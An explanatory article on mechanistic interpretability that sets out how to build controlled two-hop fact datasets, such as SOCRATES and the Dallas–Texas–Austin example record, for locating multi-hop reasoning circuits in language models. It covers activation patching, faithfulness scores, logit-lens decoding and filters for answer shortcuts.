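# Controlled and realistic datasets for finding multi-hop reasoning circuits in language models

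## What is a multi-hop circuit, and why does finding one need a special dataset?

Multi-hop reasoning means answering a question by chaining facts, so that the result of one lookup becomes the starting point of the next. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A language model that continues this prompt with "Yoko Ono" has apparently combined two facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and Yoko Ono was his spouse. Lennon's name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations of trained neural networks, investigate whether the model works out "John Lennon" internally and which of its parts do so. A multi-hop circuit is the set of parts that carry out both lookups and connect them.

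Researchers write a fact as a triple of an entity, a relation and a second entity. One lookup, from an entity and a relation to another entity, is a hop. The Imagine question chains the triples (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3):

| Symbol | Name | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | head entity | "Imagine" |
| r1 | first relation | performer |
| e2 | bridge entity | John Lennon |
| r2 | second relation | spouse |
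| e3 | answer entity | Yoko Ono |

A model that knows both facts can still fail to give the two-hop answer, because the second lookup has to start from the result of the first, and this joining step can fail by itself. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) tested this step on a simple two-hop task by taking the internal state a model produced after the first hop and substituting it for the bridge entity in a second-hop question. On combinations unlike those in training, the model failed completely to produce the answer, so the state from the first hop did not work as an input to the second. Large pretrained models have a milder version of the problem. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) selected 46 two-hop queries for which Vicuna 13B could state both single facts, and the model answered only about 20% of them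 when prompted directly.

That figure rose to about 36% when they added "Let's think step by step." This sentence prompts the model to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning before its answer. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the second hop is an ordinary one-fact question about a named person. In latent reasoning, the model writes no intermediate answer, so any combining of facts has to happen in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the two by giving the model the same question twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer. Research on multi-hop circuits mostly studies the answer-only case within a single forward pass, which is one run of the prompt through the network.

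### Where the two lookups could happen

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. It has a stack of layers, 32 in LLaMA 3 8B, and each layer updates the vector at every position. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Each layer updates these vectors using attention, which brings in information from the same position and earlier ones, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the MLP layers progressively recall stored facts. Attention and MLPs both add their output to the existing vector, so a hidden state is a running sum of the layers' outputs so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer,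 the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so in the Imagine prompt, "Imagine" is the first position where the head entity and both relations are all available. The model must produce the answer at the final "is". It could find Lennon at "Imagine", carry this to "is" through attention, and look up the spouse in later layers. Biran and colleagues report evidence for roughly this sequence, but they also point out that a model could treat "spouse of the performer of" as one relation and get from the song to Yoko Ono without ever computing Lennon. This direct lookup gives the same output as the two-step route.

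### Circuits, patching and faithfulness

Researchers draw the model as a graph to tell such routes apart. The nodes are MLPs and attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer), and an edge runs from one component to another if the first feeds into the second. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) defines a circuit as a subgraph primarily responsible for the model's output on some task. The complete graph trivially meets this definition, so researchers look for a small subgraph that also meets it.

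The main tool for finding one is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a one-fact prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome":

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect and calls for another answer, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
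3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, say the output of a single MLP, with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for the other components, layers and positions.

If the output moves, the overwritten activation carried something about the landmark on which the answer depends.

The clean prompt elicits the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary for it. The two tests can give different answers, and we should expect them to for a chain of lookups. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component in a late layer of the clean run has already received clean versions of everything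 before it. If the final position of the Imagine prompt already holds "Yoko Ono" by some late layer, patching that one hidden state into a corrupted run will restore the answer but reveal nothing about the first hop.

Once a search has produced a candidate circuit, researchers check how much of the behaviour it reproduces by itself. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, set out the usual calculation. It starts from an output metric M, for instance the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the answer that the corrupted prompt calls for. The behaviour Q is the change in that metric between the two prompts:

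Q = M(clean prompt) − M(corrupted prompt)

Researchers compute Q for the full model and again for the circuit. In the second case they hold every edge outside the circuit at its value from the corrupted prompt, so that information from the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. Faithfulness is the ratio:

faithfulness = Q(circuit) / Q(full model)

In an example with made-up numbers, the corrupted prompt asks about the song "Halo", performed by Beyoncé, so its answer is Jay-Z. M is the probability of "Yoko Ono" minus the probability of "Jay-Z". For the full model, M is 0.8 on the clean prompt and −0.6 on the corrupted one, so Q is 1.4. When only the circuit responds to the input, M is 0.52 on the clean prompt. It stays at −0.6 on the corrupted prompt, because the frozen edges hold the values they would have had there anyway. Q for the circuit is then 1.12, and faithfulness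 is 1.12 / 1.4 = 0.8, which means the circuit reproduces 80% of the change in M.

The ratio is unstable when the full model barely distinguishes the two prompts, because Q(full model) is then close to zero and small errors are greatly magnified. Wu and colleagues measure how far faithfulness is from its ideal value of 1. For one sentence, this distance was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges and around 80 with a larger circuit. They attribute such extremes mainly to the division, since the circuit's actual output need not be far from the full model's. The score also depends on how the experimenter disables the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier works and found that no two used the same procedure, and that seemingly minor changes in procedure changed the scores a lot. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports similar sensitivity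 for patching itself.

Faithfulness measures how much of a model's behaviour a circuit accounts for, but not whether that behaviour was reasoning. This is a further problem for multi-hop work, and no choice of procedure removes it. If a model has memorised an association between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, a circuit containing only that association can still have a faithfulness close to 1.

### Reading an entity out of a hidden state

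An obvious way to settle that is to look for John Lennon in the activations. The logit lens does this by treating an intermediate layer as the last one. It multiplies a hidden state h by the model's output matrix W, which normally turns the final vector into logits, and converts the result to probabilities, softmax(Wh). If "John" ranks near the top at the position of "Imagine", that suggests the model has found the bridge. The method is crude, especially in early layers, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

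Patchscopes, developed by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, uses a model to decode its own hidden states. The experimenter saves a hidden state from the original prompt, then runs a second prompt that lists a few names, each with a short description, and ends with a placeholder "x". This format encourages the model to describe an entity. The saved state replaces the hidden state at "x", and the model continues the text. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied this to "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, states from the first two layers produced a description of Wales as a country in the United Kingdom, layer 5 produced the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and layer 6 produced Diana herself. The logit lens is a special case of Patchscopes in which the saved state goes straight to the final layer.

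A third option is a trained probe, a small classifier fitted to predict some property from hidden states. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that a probe's accuracy measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether the model uses it causally. The same caution applies to Patchscopes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers that run after the insertion can add information, so a decoded "John Lennon" does not prove that the saved state contained the name. The state might have held only the song's identity, and the second run might have supplied the singer.

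Even when we correctly decode information from a model, the model may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a small network built so that a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. The same happens in trained models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739 on trials where the model had answered incorrectly. On two-hop questions, Biran and colleagues could often decode the bridge even when the model's answer was wrong. The reverse also happens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found positions where patching flipped the prediction although probes could recover little about the count.

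If changing an intermediate result changes the answer, that is evidence that the model uses the result. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. The experimenter then replaces the state at that location with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output must become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The partial sum plays the same role as the bridge entity in a two-hop question.

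*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) applies this test to chains of ten hops, in a model that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly. The experimenters used probes to locate the part of the state that encoded a bridge entity, and replaced only that part with its counterpart from a chain with a different starting entity. By the fifth loop, the model gave the answer implied by the replacement in 77.3 to 97.9% of cases. As a control, they took the replacement from chains that had reached the same bridge entity through other relations, and the model kept its original answer more than 99% of the time. I think these results together are much stronger evidence than decoding alone, though they come from an unusual architecture.

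### Why the prompts are part of the result

The same swap on the Imagine prompt is harder to interpret. A hidden state taken from the "Halo" prompt may carry Beyoncé, but it may also carry "Halo", and a memorised link from song to spouse would then produce "Jay-Z" without a second hop. More patching on the same pair of prompts cannot resolve this, because patching detects only what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses components that register that the question is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country, because they behave the same in both runs.

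In the pair of songs, the head entity, the bridge and the answer all change, while the words "spouse" and "performer" stay fixed. A search on this pair will pick up anything that carries the song's identity to the output, whether through two lookups in sequence or a single association, and will tend to miss whatever processes the relations. The ambiguity between two lookups and a single association does not arise with a single-fact prompt, which has no bridge. A two-hop dataset has to be built so that these two mechanisms would produce different results.

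The circuit found for a task can also depend on how the prompts are worded. Wu and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun) and found that their sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. They conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible because nobody can test every phrasing. Their evidence comes from small models and simple tasks, and it is unclear whether it carries over to factual questions in larger models.

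A probe dataset is the set of inputs on which researchers run a trained model in order to explain it. For a language model, these inputs are prompts. The term is unrelated to trained probes. Research on image classifiers also uses it, and *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compared explanations generated from two probe datasets. The explanation for the prediction "corn field" highlighted dogs with one dataset but not with the other.

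Circuit searches usually average each edge's importance over many prompts, so the choice of prompts in a multi-hop probe dataset matters even more. If the model combines two facts on some prompts and looks up the answer directly on the rest, the average mixes the two mechanisms, and the resulting circuit may describe neither.

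## What must each example contain that a single-hop example does not?

Each example in a probe dataset is a record containing a prompt and the information an experimenter needs to patch activations, decode them and score the answer. For a prompt about one fact, the record is short. For example, *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) uses 225 country–capital prompts, made by filling each of 15 templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", with 15 countries.

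Each prompt comes with a subject (France), a relation (capital), an object (Paris) and a matched alternative, which is a similar prompt about a different country. To test one component of GPT-2 small, Lv and colleagues averaged its activation over many prompts about other countries, then replaced its activation in the France run with that average. The average keeps what the prompts share, such as the request for a capital, but loses the identity of the country. If the logit for "Paris" then falls, the component was carrying information about France.

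Attention heads L9H8 (layer 9, head 8) and L10H0 (layer 10, head 0) had the largest effect. Both attend mainly to the country's name and copy it to the final position. L9H8 seems to specialise in countries, because it was inactive on a second set of prompts that ask which company developed a product.

A two-hop record has the same parts and several more:

| Field | Single-hop record | Two-hop record |
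|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "The capital of France is" | "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" |
| Named entity | France | "Imagine" (head) |
| Relations | capital | performer, then spouse |
| Unnamed entity | none | John Lennon (bridge) |
| Answer | Paris | Yoko Ono |
| Matched alternative | another country | another song, or another relation |
| Partner questions | none | "The performer of Imagine is"; "The spouse of John Lennon is" |
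| Aliases | answer | head, bridge and answer |
| Composition type | none | song, performer, spouse |
| Token positions | subject; final token | end of the bridge's description; final token |

### What the extra fields are for

The record includes the bridge because the experimenter has to know which name to look for in the hidden states and which intermediate result a swap should change. The partner questions test each fact separately, mainly to check that the model knows both.

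The head, bridge and answer entities all need aliases. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, store a set of aliases for each entity in SOCRATES, their dataset of 7,232 two-hop queries. The answer's aliases prevent a correct answer from being marked wrong because the model used another name. The bridge's aliases help to detect responses that state the bridge before the answer, such as "1984, United States" in reply to a question about the Olympics in someone's birth year. Yang and colleagues exclude these responses because the reasoning is explicit. They use the head's and answer's aliases to search training text for documents that mention both entities, since the model could learn a shortcut from such documents.

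The composition type matters because an average over a mixed dataset can mostly reflect one kind of question. In SOCRATES, 4,484 of the 7,232 queries, or 62%, ask who won a prize in the year a person was born. Performance also differs between types. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recall both facts, it correctly answered 82.6% of the queries whose bridge was a country, but only 6.7% of those whose bridge was a year. Experimenters also need the type to choose suitable replacements. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) draws its replacement head entities from the same composition type, for example replacing "the singer of 'Superstition'" with "the singer of 'Thriller'".

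Each example must record the token position where the description of the bridge ends. Biran and colleagues searched for the bridge at t1, the last token of the head entity, and for the answer at t2, the last token of the prompt. In their templates, the description of the bridge also ends at t1, but this isn't true of all prompts. One query in Yang and colleagues begins "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born" and has as its answer the host country of that year's Summer Olympics. The description there ends at "born", so a script that always used the name's position would read the hidden state before the model had processed the whole first hop. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of factual recall in several languages, marks the subject and relation tokens of each prompt by hand for a similar purpose, then blocks attention from the final token to each of them.

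Token positions depend on the tokenizer, so the experimenter has to recompute them for every model. It also helps to record how many tokens each entity has. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that the token just after the subject had a larger causal effect when the subject was a single token. It attributes this to longer names giving the model several positions over which to accumulate knowledge. If the clean prompt has a one-token name and the corrupted prompt has a three-token name, the positions no longer line up, and the model may also do the relevant computation at a different position.

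### Checking that the model knows both facts

A wrong two-hop answer is uninformative if the model never knew one of the facts. Researchers can check this by asking the model about each fact separately and keeping the item only if both answers are correct. *Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to a set of 82,020 two-hop items in five languages. It also required the model to fail two control prompts with part of the question removed, to filter out items the model could answer through shortcuts. For Llama 3.1 70B in English, 10,059 items passed, about one in eight, and the model gave the correct two-hop answer on 3,538 of them. For Qwen 2.5 72B, only 4,101 passed. Because the items that pass depend on the model, two models tested on the same dataset may be tested on quite different questions.

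Biran and colleagues required the model to complete both single-hop prompts correctly when it got the two-hop prompt wrong, but only the first when it got the two-hop prompt right. If a model answers "Yoko Ono" to the two-hop prompt but fails on "The spouse of John Lennon is", it may have reached the answer without the second fact, and including that record could produce a false circuit. Their separate shortcut filters would remove some of these cases. Checking the second hop as well takes one more prompt per record.

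The partner questions can also help to locate a circuit. Kim and colleagues estimated how much each attention head h matters for the first-hop question, the two-hop question and the second-hop question, and combined the three estimates into a score:

score(h) = z(first hop) + z(two-hop) − z(second hop)

Here z puts the importance values for each type of question on a common scale. A head scores highly if it matters when the model has to find the bridge but not when the prompt names it. Disabling the high-scoring heads shared by all five languages raised the loss on the correct two-hop answer 39 to 89 times as much as disabling random heads. Ranking the heads by the two-hop term alone gave almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.962), so subtracting the other two terms mainly narrowed the list of candidates.

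### Which facts can form a chain

The Imagine question works as an illustration but would make a poor dataset record, because both of its relations have several correct values. Many artists besides Lennon have performed the song, and Lennon married twice, so "Cynthia Powell" is also a true answer. If a model retrieves another performer and then that person's spouse, it has done two-hop reasoning, but an experimenter looking for Lennon and Yoko Ono will record two failures. Yang and colleagues avoid this by excluding relations that usually have several values, such as a person's children, and individual facts with more than one answer.

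The answers to the clean and corrupted prompts should have different first tokens. The usual metric M compares the probabilities of the two answers at the final position, where the model produces only one token. "New Delhi" and "New York", for example, may both begin with the token "New", in which case M is zero on both prompts and no patch can change it. The two bridges should also have different first tokens, because the logit lens reads one token at a time. A tokenizer that splits years into pieces can give 1984 and 1988 the same first token. The bridge and its own answer should have different first tokens too. If the bridge is Mexico and the answer is Mexico City, the token "Mexico" in a hidden state could mean either.

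The bridge also has to be the answer to one question and the subject of another, which rules out many entities. For example, a blood type can be the last item in a chain, but few facts have a blood type as their subject. In the dataset behind *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), heads are often people or creative works, bridges are frequently organisations or places, and most answers are people or places. Biran and colleagues handled this constraint by choosing the bridges first. They took entities with many entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and attached one fact on each side. This is efficient, but I expect it to favour well-known bridges, which models have probably read a lot about.

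When an entity appears as both the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second, the experimenter can compare the hidden state at the end of "the performer of Imagine" with the one at "John Lennon" in the second-hop question. This comparison is useful because, as the *Identity Bridge* experiment showed, a model can complete the first hop and still produce a state that does not work as an input to the second.

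### Why word order matters

There are two natural ways to ask for the capital of the state that Dallas is in:

- **Relations first:** "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The order is r2, r1, e1.
- **Entity first:** "Dallas is in the state whose capital is". The order is e1, r1, r2.

Because attention reaches only backwards, the model has different information at "Dallas" in the two prompts.

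In the relations-first prompt, as in the Imagine prompt, the model has already read the whole question by the time it reaches the head entity. Biran and colleagues used this order and could decode the bridge at the head entity's last token in 41 to 78% of cases, depending on the model and whether it answered correctly. If "Texas" is decodable at "Dallas", the model may have carried out the first hop there in response to the question, or it may associate Dallas with Texas whatever the question is. If "Austin" is decodable there too, the model may have finished both hops or looked the answer up directly, and we can't tell which from the city token alone.

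Some evidence suggests that entity tokens take in information from earlier parts of a prompt. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied one-fact prompts that contain a time phrase. Blocking attention from the subject tokens to that phrase made the prediction worse, so the model was using the phrase while it processed the subject. An earlier relation could plausibly affect "Dallas" in the same way, but the experiment did not test two-hop questions.

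In the entity-first prompt, the hidden state at "Dallas" is the same whatever comes after it. For example, "Dallas is in the state whose capital is" and "Dallas is a city whose mayor is" give identical activations at "Dallas". Finding "Texas" there shows only what the model associates with Dallas by default, whatever the question, so the token is a useful baseline.

The model cannot begin the first hop in response to the question until it reaches "state", or the second until it reaches "capital". *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found this pattern with the entity-first order. The bridge had a high probability at the first relation's token by layer 5, and the answer's probability rose at the second relation's token after that layer. At "state", the model has not yet read that the question asks for a capital, so a bridge found there cannot be a by-product of looking up the answer.

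This order has two weaknesses. The final "is" can still attend directly to "Dallas", so a direct lookup remains possible later in the prompt. Also, "Dallas is in the state" often continues with "of Texas". The model predicts the next token at every position, so "Texas" may be present at "state" because it is likely to come soon.

Word order also doesn't fully determine where the bridge will appear. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) used nested questions with the entity at the end, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of" followed by further relations and a name. Trained probes found all the bridges consistently only at the last token before the answer. Examining every position is therefore safer than assuming the bridge will be at the entity.

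Translating a question can unintentionally change its word order. Kim and colleagues give a Korean question about the capital of Rod Laver's country that begins with his name, followed by the word for nationality and then the word for capital. The natural English version begins with "capital". They found that the heads specific to each language barely overlapped. In Llama, the only pairs with any overlap were Korean with Japanese and Chinese with Japanese, all languages that normally put the possessor first. Word order may partly explain this pattern, alongside script and vocabulary.

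Word order affects the measurements even for single facts. When Lv and colleagues changed "the capital of X is" to "X's capital is", heads L9H8 and L10H0 remained important, but the probability of the country's name fell from about 50% to 5% at layer 9, where the model now favoured "located". Adding one or two worked examples to the prompt removed the difference. A model could therefore fail a knowledge check because of the phrasing, so the partner questions should match the wording of the two-hop prompt as closely as possible.

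### What paired prompts revealed, and what they left out

In *Memory Injections*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) built an early dataset of this kind, pairing each multi-hop prompt with a single-hop prompt that has the same answer but names the bridge. They automatically generated 1,000 pairs from the fact triples in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a question-answering dataset, using templates such as "The r2 of the r1 of s1 is". One generated prompt was "The country of citizenship of the director of Lilli's Marriage is", with the expected answer "Dutch". The sentence calls for the name of a country, so a model that knows the fact probably won't answer "Dutch". Because many generated pairs had such flaws, they also wrote 106 pairs by hand, and two outside reviewers checked the facts and grammar. One of these pairs is "St. Peter's Basilica is in the city of" and "The biggest church in the world is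 in the city of".

Sakarvadia and colleagues then used a version of the logit lens to compare what individual attention heads wrote to the final position. For "Russia is mostly located on the continent of", the top tokens from L9H8 in GPT-2 small included "Moscow", "Russian" and "Putin". For "The largest country in the world is mostly located on the continent of", the same head produced commas and words such as "the" and "and". They concluded that in multi-hop prompts, attention heads often fail to retrieve information about the unnamed entity.

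This head appears to be the one that Lv and colleagues later found copying country names to the final position. If so, the contrast has a simpler explanation. The second prompt contains no country name, so L9H8 would have nothing to copy even if another part of the model had worked out "Russia".

To repair the supposed failure, they added the missing name to the model's activations, a technique they call memory injection:

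1. Take the bridge's name, such as "The Great Barrier Reef", and split it into tokens.
2. Make a vector b with a 1 for each of those tokens and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary.
3. Multiply b by the transpose of the output matrix W, which turns it into a vector the size of a hidden state.
4. Multiply this by a strength τ and add it to the output a of one attention layer, so that the new output is a + τWᵀb.

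With this injection, the probability of "Australia" after "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of" rose by 189%. They tried many layers and strengths and reported the best combination for each model and dataset:

| Prompt pairs | Model | Answer probability, single-hop | Answer probability, multi-hop | Average gain from best injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 hand-written | GPT-2 small | 0.157 | 0.087 | 45% |
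| 106 hand-written | GPT-2 large | 0.28 | 0.157 | 68% |
| 1,000 generated | GPT-2 small | 0.0007 | 0.00086 | 424% |
| 1,000 generated | GPT-2 large | 0.0023 | 0.002 | 204% |

The 424% figure is the least informative of the four. On the generated prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct answer a probability of less than 0.1% even when the prompt named the bridge, so there was no working second hop to restore. A fivefold increase still leaves that probability under half a percent. The hand-written pairs are better evidence because the model did considerably better on them when the prompt named the bridge, and injecting the name recovered some of that improvement.

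As a control, they injected common words, such as frequent nouns and adjectives. These lowered the answer's probability by 4 to 10% on average on the hand-written prompts, but raised it by up to 17.6% in GPT-2 large on the generated ones. A stricter control would inject the wrong bridge, such as another reef, and test whether the answer changes to match. Sakarvadia's master's thesis, *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024), extended the experiments to seven models and compared ways of encoding the name. Running the name through the model's earlier layers before injecting it gave an average gain of 882%, compared with 182% for the original method. These averages again include the generated prompts, which had tiny starting probabilities.

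The pairs lack a first-hop question. Sakarvadia and colleagues note that the model can identify the Great Barrier Reef when asked, but the dataset doesn't include this check for every pair. When the model fails on a multi-hop prompt, it may not know the first fact, may know it but not retrieve it, or may retrieve it but be unable to use it. Injecting the name could help in all three cases. In the hand-written pairs, the multi-hop prompts average 13 tokens and the single-hop prompts just under 10, which makes it difficult to patch from one to the other position by position.

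### A complete record

The Dallas question can fill every field:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts | (Dallas, state, Texas); (Texas, capital, Austin) |
| Composition type | city, state, state capital |
| Aliases | Dallas: City of Dallas. Texas: TX, State of Texas, Lone Star State. Austin: City of Austin; Austin, Texas |
| First-hop question | "The state containing Dallas is" (Texas) |
| Second-hop question | "The capital of Texas is" (Austin) |
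| Two-hop prompt, relations first | "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" |
| Positions in that prompt | description of bridge ends at token 7, "Dallas"; model predicts answer at token 8, "is" |
| Two-hop prompt, entity first | "Dallas is in the state whose capital is" |
| Positions in that prompt | description of bridge ends at token 5, "state"; model predicts answer at token 8, "is" |
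| Matched alternative | Oakland, California, Sacramento, in the same templates |
| First tokens | different for Austin and Sacramento, for Texas and California, and for Texas and Austin |
| Shortcut controls | the two-hop prompt without "Dallas", and without the first relation |
| Results for each model | its replies to both partner questions, both two-hop prompts and the controls |

The positions assume one token per word and no special token at the start, which the experimenter has to confirm for each tokenizer. The aliases leave out "Dallas, Texas" because a prompt that used it would reveal the bridge. Oregon and Georgia also have smaller cities called Dallas, so it helps to store a database identifier alongside the name.

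This record would probably not qualify for SOCRATES even with every field filled in. Yang and colleagues discard any query whose head and answer appear together in a document in their search corpus, and many documents mention both Dallas and Austin.

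## How can shortcuts be detected and filtered out?

A shortcut is a route to the correct answer that does not combine the two facts. For the Dallas question, the obvious shortcut is a head–answer association, a learned link between "Dallas" and "Austin" that could produce the answer without using Texas. *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example: "The capital city of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". The tower is in Paris, so the two names often appear together in training text, and a model can produce the answer without using France.

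A model can also guess the answer from the relations alone. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, who built SOCRATES, discuss the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country, so it is a sensible guess no matter who is named, and here it is correct.

Sometimes the head entity's name contains a clue to the answer. The prompt "The capital of the country where the University of Warsaw is located is" includes its own answer, "Warsaw". The clue can also be less direct. "Roberto Benigni" shares no word with "Italian", but a model asked for the official language of the country where he was born could guess the answer because the name looks Italian.

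A guess from the relations is the easiest of these to notice during a circuit search. If the experimenter replaces Johansson with someone born in 1988, the answer should change to South Korea. A guessing model will still output "United States", so Q, the change in the output metric between the clean and corrupted prompts, will be close to zero and there will be no behaviour for a circuit to explain. Associations and name clues can't be noticed this way. If the University of Vienna replaces the University of Warsaw, the answer changes from Warsaw to Vienna, just as it would if the model had reasoned through Poland and Austria. Patching would then find components that copy a city's name from the head entity to the end of the prompt, and the resulting circuit could have a faithfulness close to 1.

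### Deleting part of the question

The cheapest filter removes a piece of the question that the model needs for reasoning and checks whether the answer survives. Biran and colleagues run two such tests on each question:

1. **Delete the head entity.** "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" becomes "The spouse of the performer is". A model that still answers "Yoko Ono" is producing a popular answer to this type of question.
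2. **Delete the first relation.** The prompt becomes "The spouse of Imagine is". A model that still answers "Yoko Ono" probably has a strong association between the song and her name.

They discard a question for a given model if the model answers correctly in either test. Deleting the first relation should also catch many questions where a name hints at the answer, since a model may still complete "The capital of the University of Warsaw is" with "Warsaw".

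Biran and colleagues started with 82,020 questions, and the two tests removed between 9.7% (for Pythia 12B) and 14.2% (for LLaMA 3 70B) of them. These percentages make shortcuts look rarer than they are, because questions that the model cannot answer at all also pass the filter, and they may make up most of what remains. Measuring how common shortcuts are would require knowing what share of the model's correct answers the tests removed. After filtering and sampling up to 100 questions for each type of bridge entity, Biran and colleagues had only 388 correctly answered questions for LLaMA 2 7B and 172 for Pythia 12B. Their evidence for a two-step pathway inside these models comes from sets of this size.

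Deletion tests can miss shortcuts or flag ones that don't exist. "The spouse of Imagine is" is a strange sentence, so a model might fail to complete it sensibly even if it strongly associates the song with Yoko Ono. The tests also use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. If the model gives "Yoko" a probability of 0.30 after the deletion and "John" 0.35, the question passes, although the association is strong enough to contribute a lot to the answer on the full prompt. Recording the probability of the correct answer, instead of only a pass or a fail, would reveal such cases.

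The filter can also discard good questions. Given "the spouse of Imagine", a capable model might fill in the missing relation, find John Lennon and then look up his wife. This is two-hop reasoning, but the filter would treat it as a shortcut. This error only makes the sample smaller, so it is less harmful for circuit work than keeping a bad question, which can put the wrong mechanism into the circuit.

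### Searching the training text

Yang, Kassner and colleagues instead look for the source of the shortcut and discard any question whose head entity and answer appear in the same document.

This filter would remove the Johansson question. Johansson is American, so many documents mention both her and the United States for reasons unrelated to the Olympics. The model could have learned the association from any of them.

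Most developers do not publish their training data, so Yang, Kassner and colleagues searched a proxy corpus of about 4.8 billion documents. They audited an older dataset, Compositional Celebrities, in a similar way. It contains two-hop questions based on when and where celebrities were born. For 85.3% of these questions, the head and the answer appeared together in Dolma, an openly available collection of training text. A high score on the dataset could therefore come from two-hop reasoning, associations between the head and the answer, or a mixture of the two.

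The audit does not show that models used shortcuts on 85.3% of the questions. A single shared document among billions may not be enough for a model to learn a shortcut, and the two names might be far apart in a long list where nothing connects them. Counting shared documents, or passages where the names appear close together, would probably predict shortcuts better than this strict yes-or-no test. The test is still reasonable for a dataset meant to exclude shortcuts, because it errs towards discarding questions.

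The absence of shared documents is also weaker evidence against a shortcut than it seems. The actual training data may include a document that the proxy corpus lacks, and a search can miss a nickname, a misspelling or a translation. Other kinds of shortcut do not depend on shared documents. A model can guess a frequent Olympic host for a person it has barely read about, or infer a nationality from a surname it has never seen. SOCRATES therefore needs separate rules against guessing and partial matches between names. Even when a question passes every rule, a model could still answer it by direct lookup.

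The deletion and co-occurrence filters are best used together because each can detect associations that the other misses. The deletion filter tests a particular model's behaviour, so it can detect associations the model learned from documents nobody can search. The co-occurrence search can find associations too weak to produce the answer when part of the prompt is deleted, and it only has to be run once for all models.

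### Checking what the model writes

Some shortcuts are visible in the output. A model asked about the Olympics might reply "the United States, Australia or Greece". A script that looks for the correct answer anywhere in the text would mark this reply correct, even though the model only listed candidates. Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude such responses.

They also exclude responses that state the bridge first, such as "1984, United States". These responses cause a particular problem in circuit searches, which usually score the next token at the end of the prompt. The model is about to write "1984" there, so the probability of "United" is low and the script records a failure. A script that scores the whole response instead records a success and counts it as latent reasoning. Both are wrong, because the model did the first lookup silently and then used its own written answer to do the second.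 Generating a few tokens for each question and reading them before any patching would prevent both mistakes.

### What SOCRATES measured

After all this filtering, SOCRATES has 7,232 questions of 17 composition types. Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested 41 models on it, all from 2024 or earlier. Their main measure is latent composability, which they calculate only over questions whose two single facts the model knows and for which its response is usable:

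latent composability = correct two-hop answers without the bridge written out / all usable questions with both facts known

If a model knows both facts behind 1,000 usable questions and gives the right two-hop answer to 84 of them, its latent composability is 8.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had this score.

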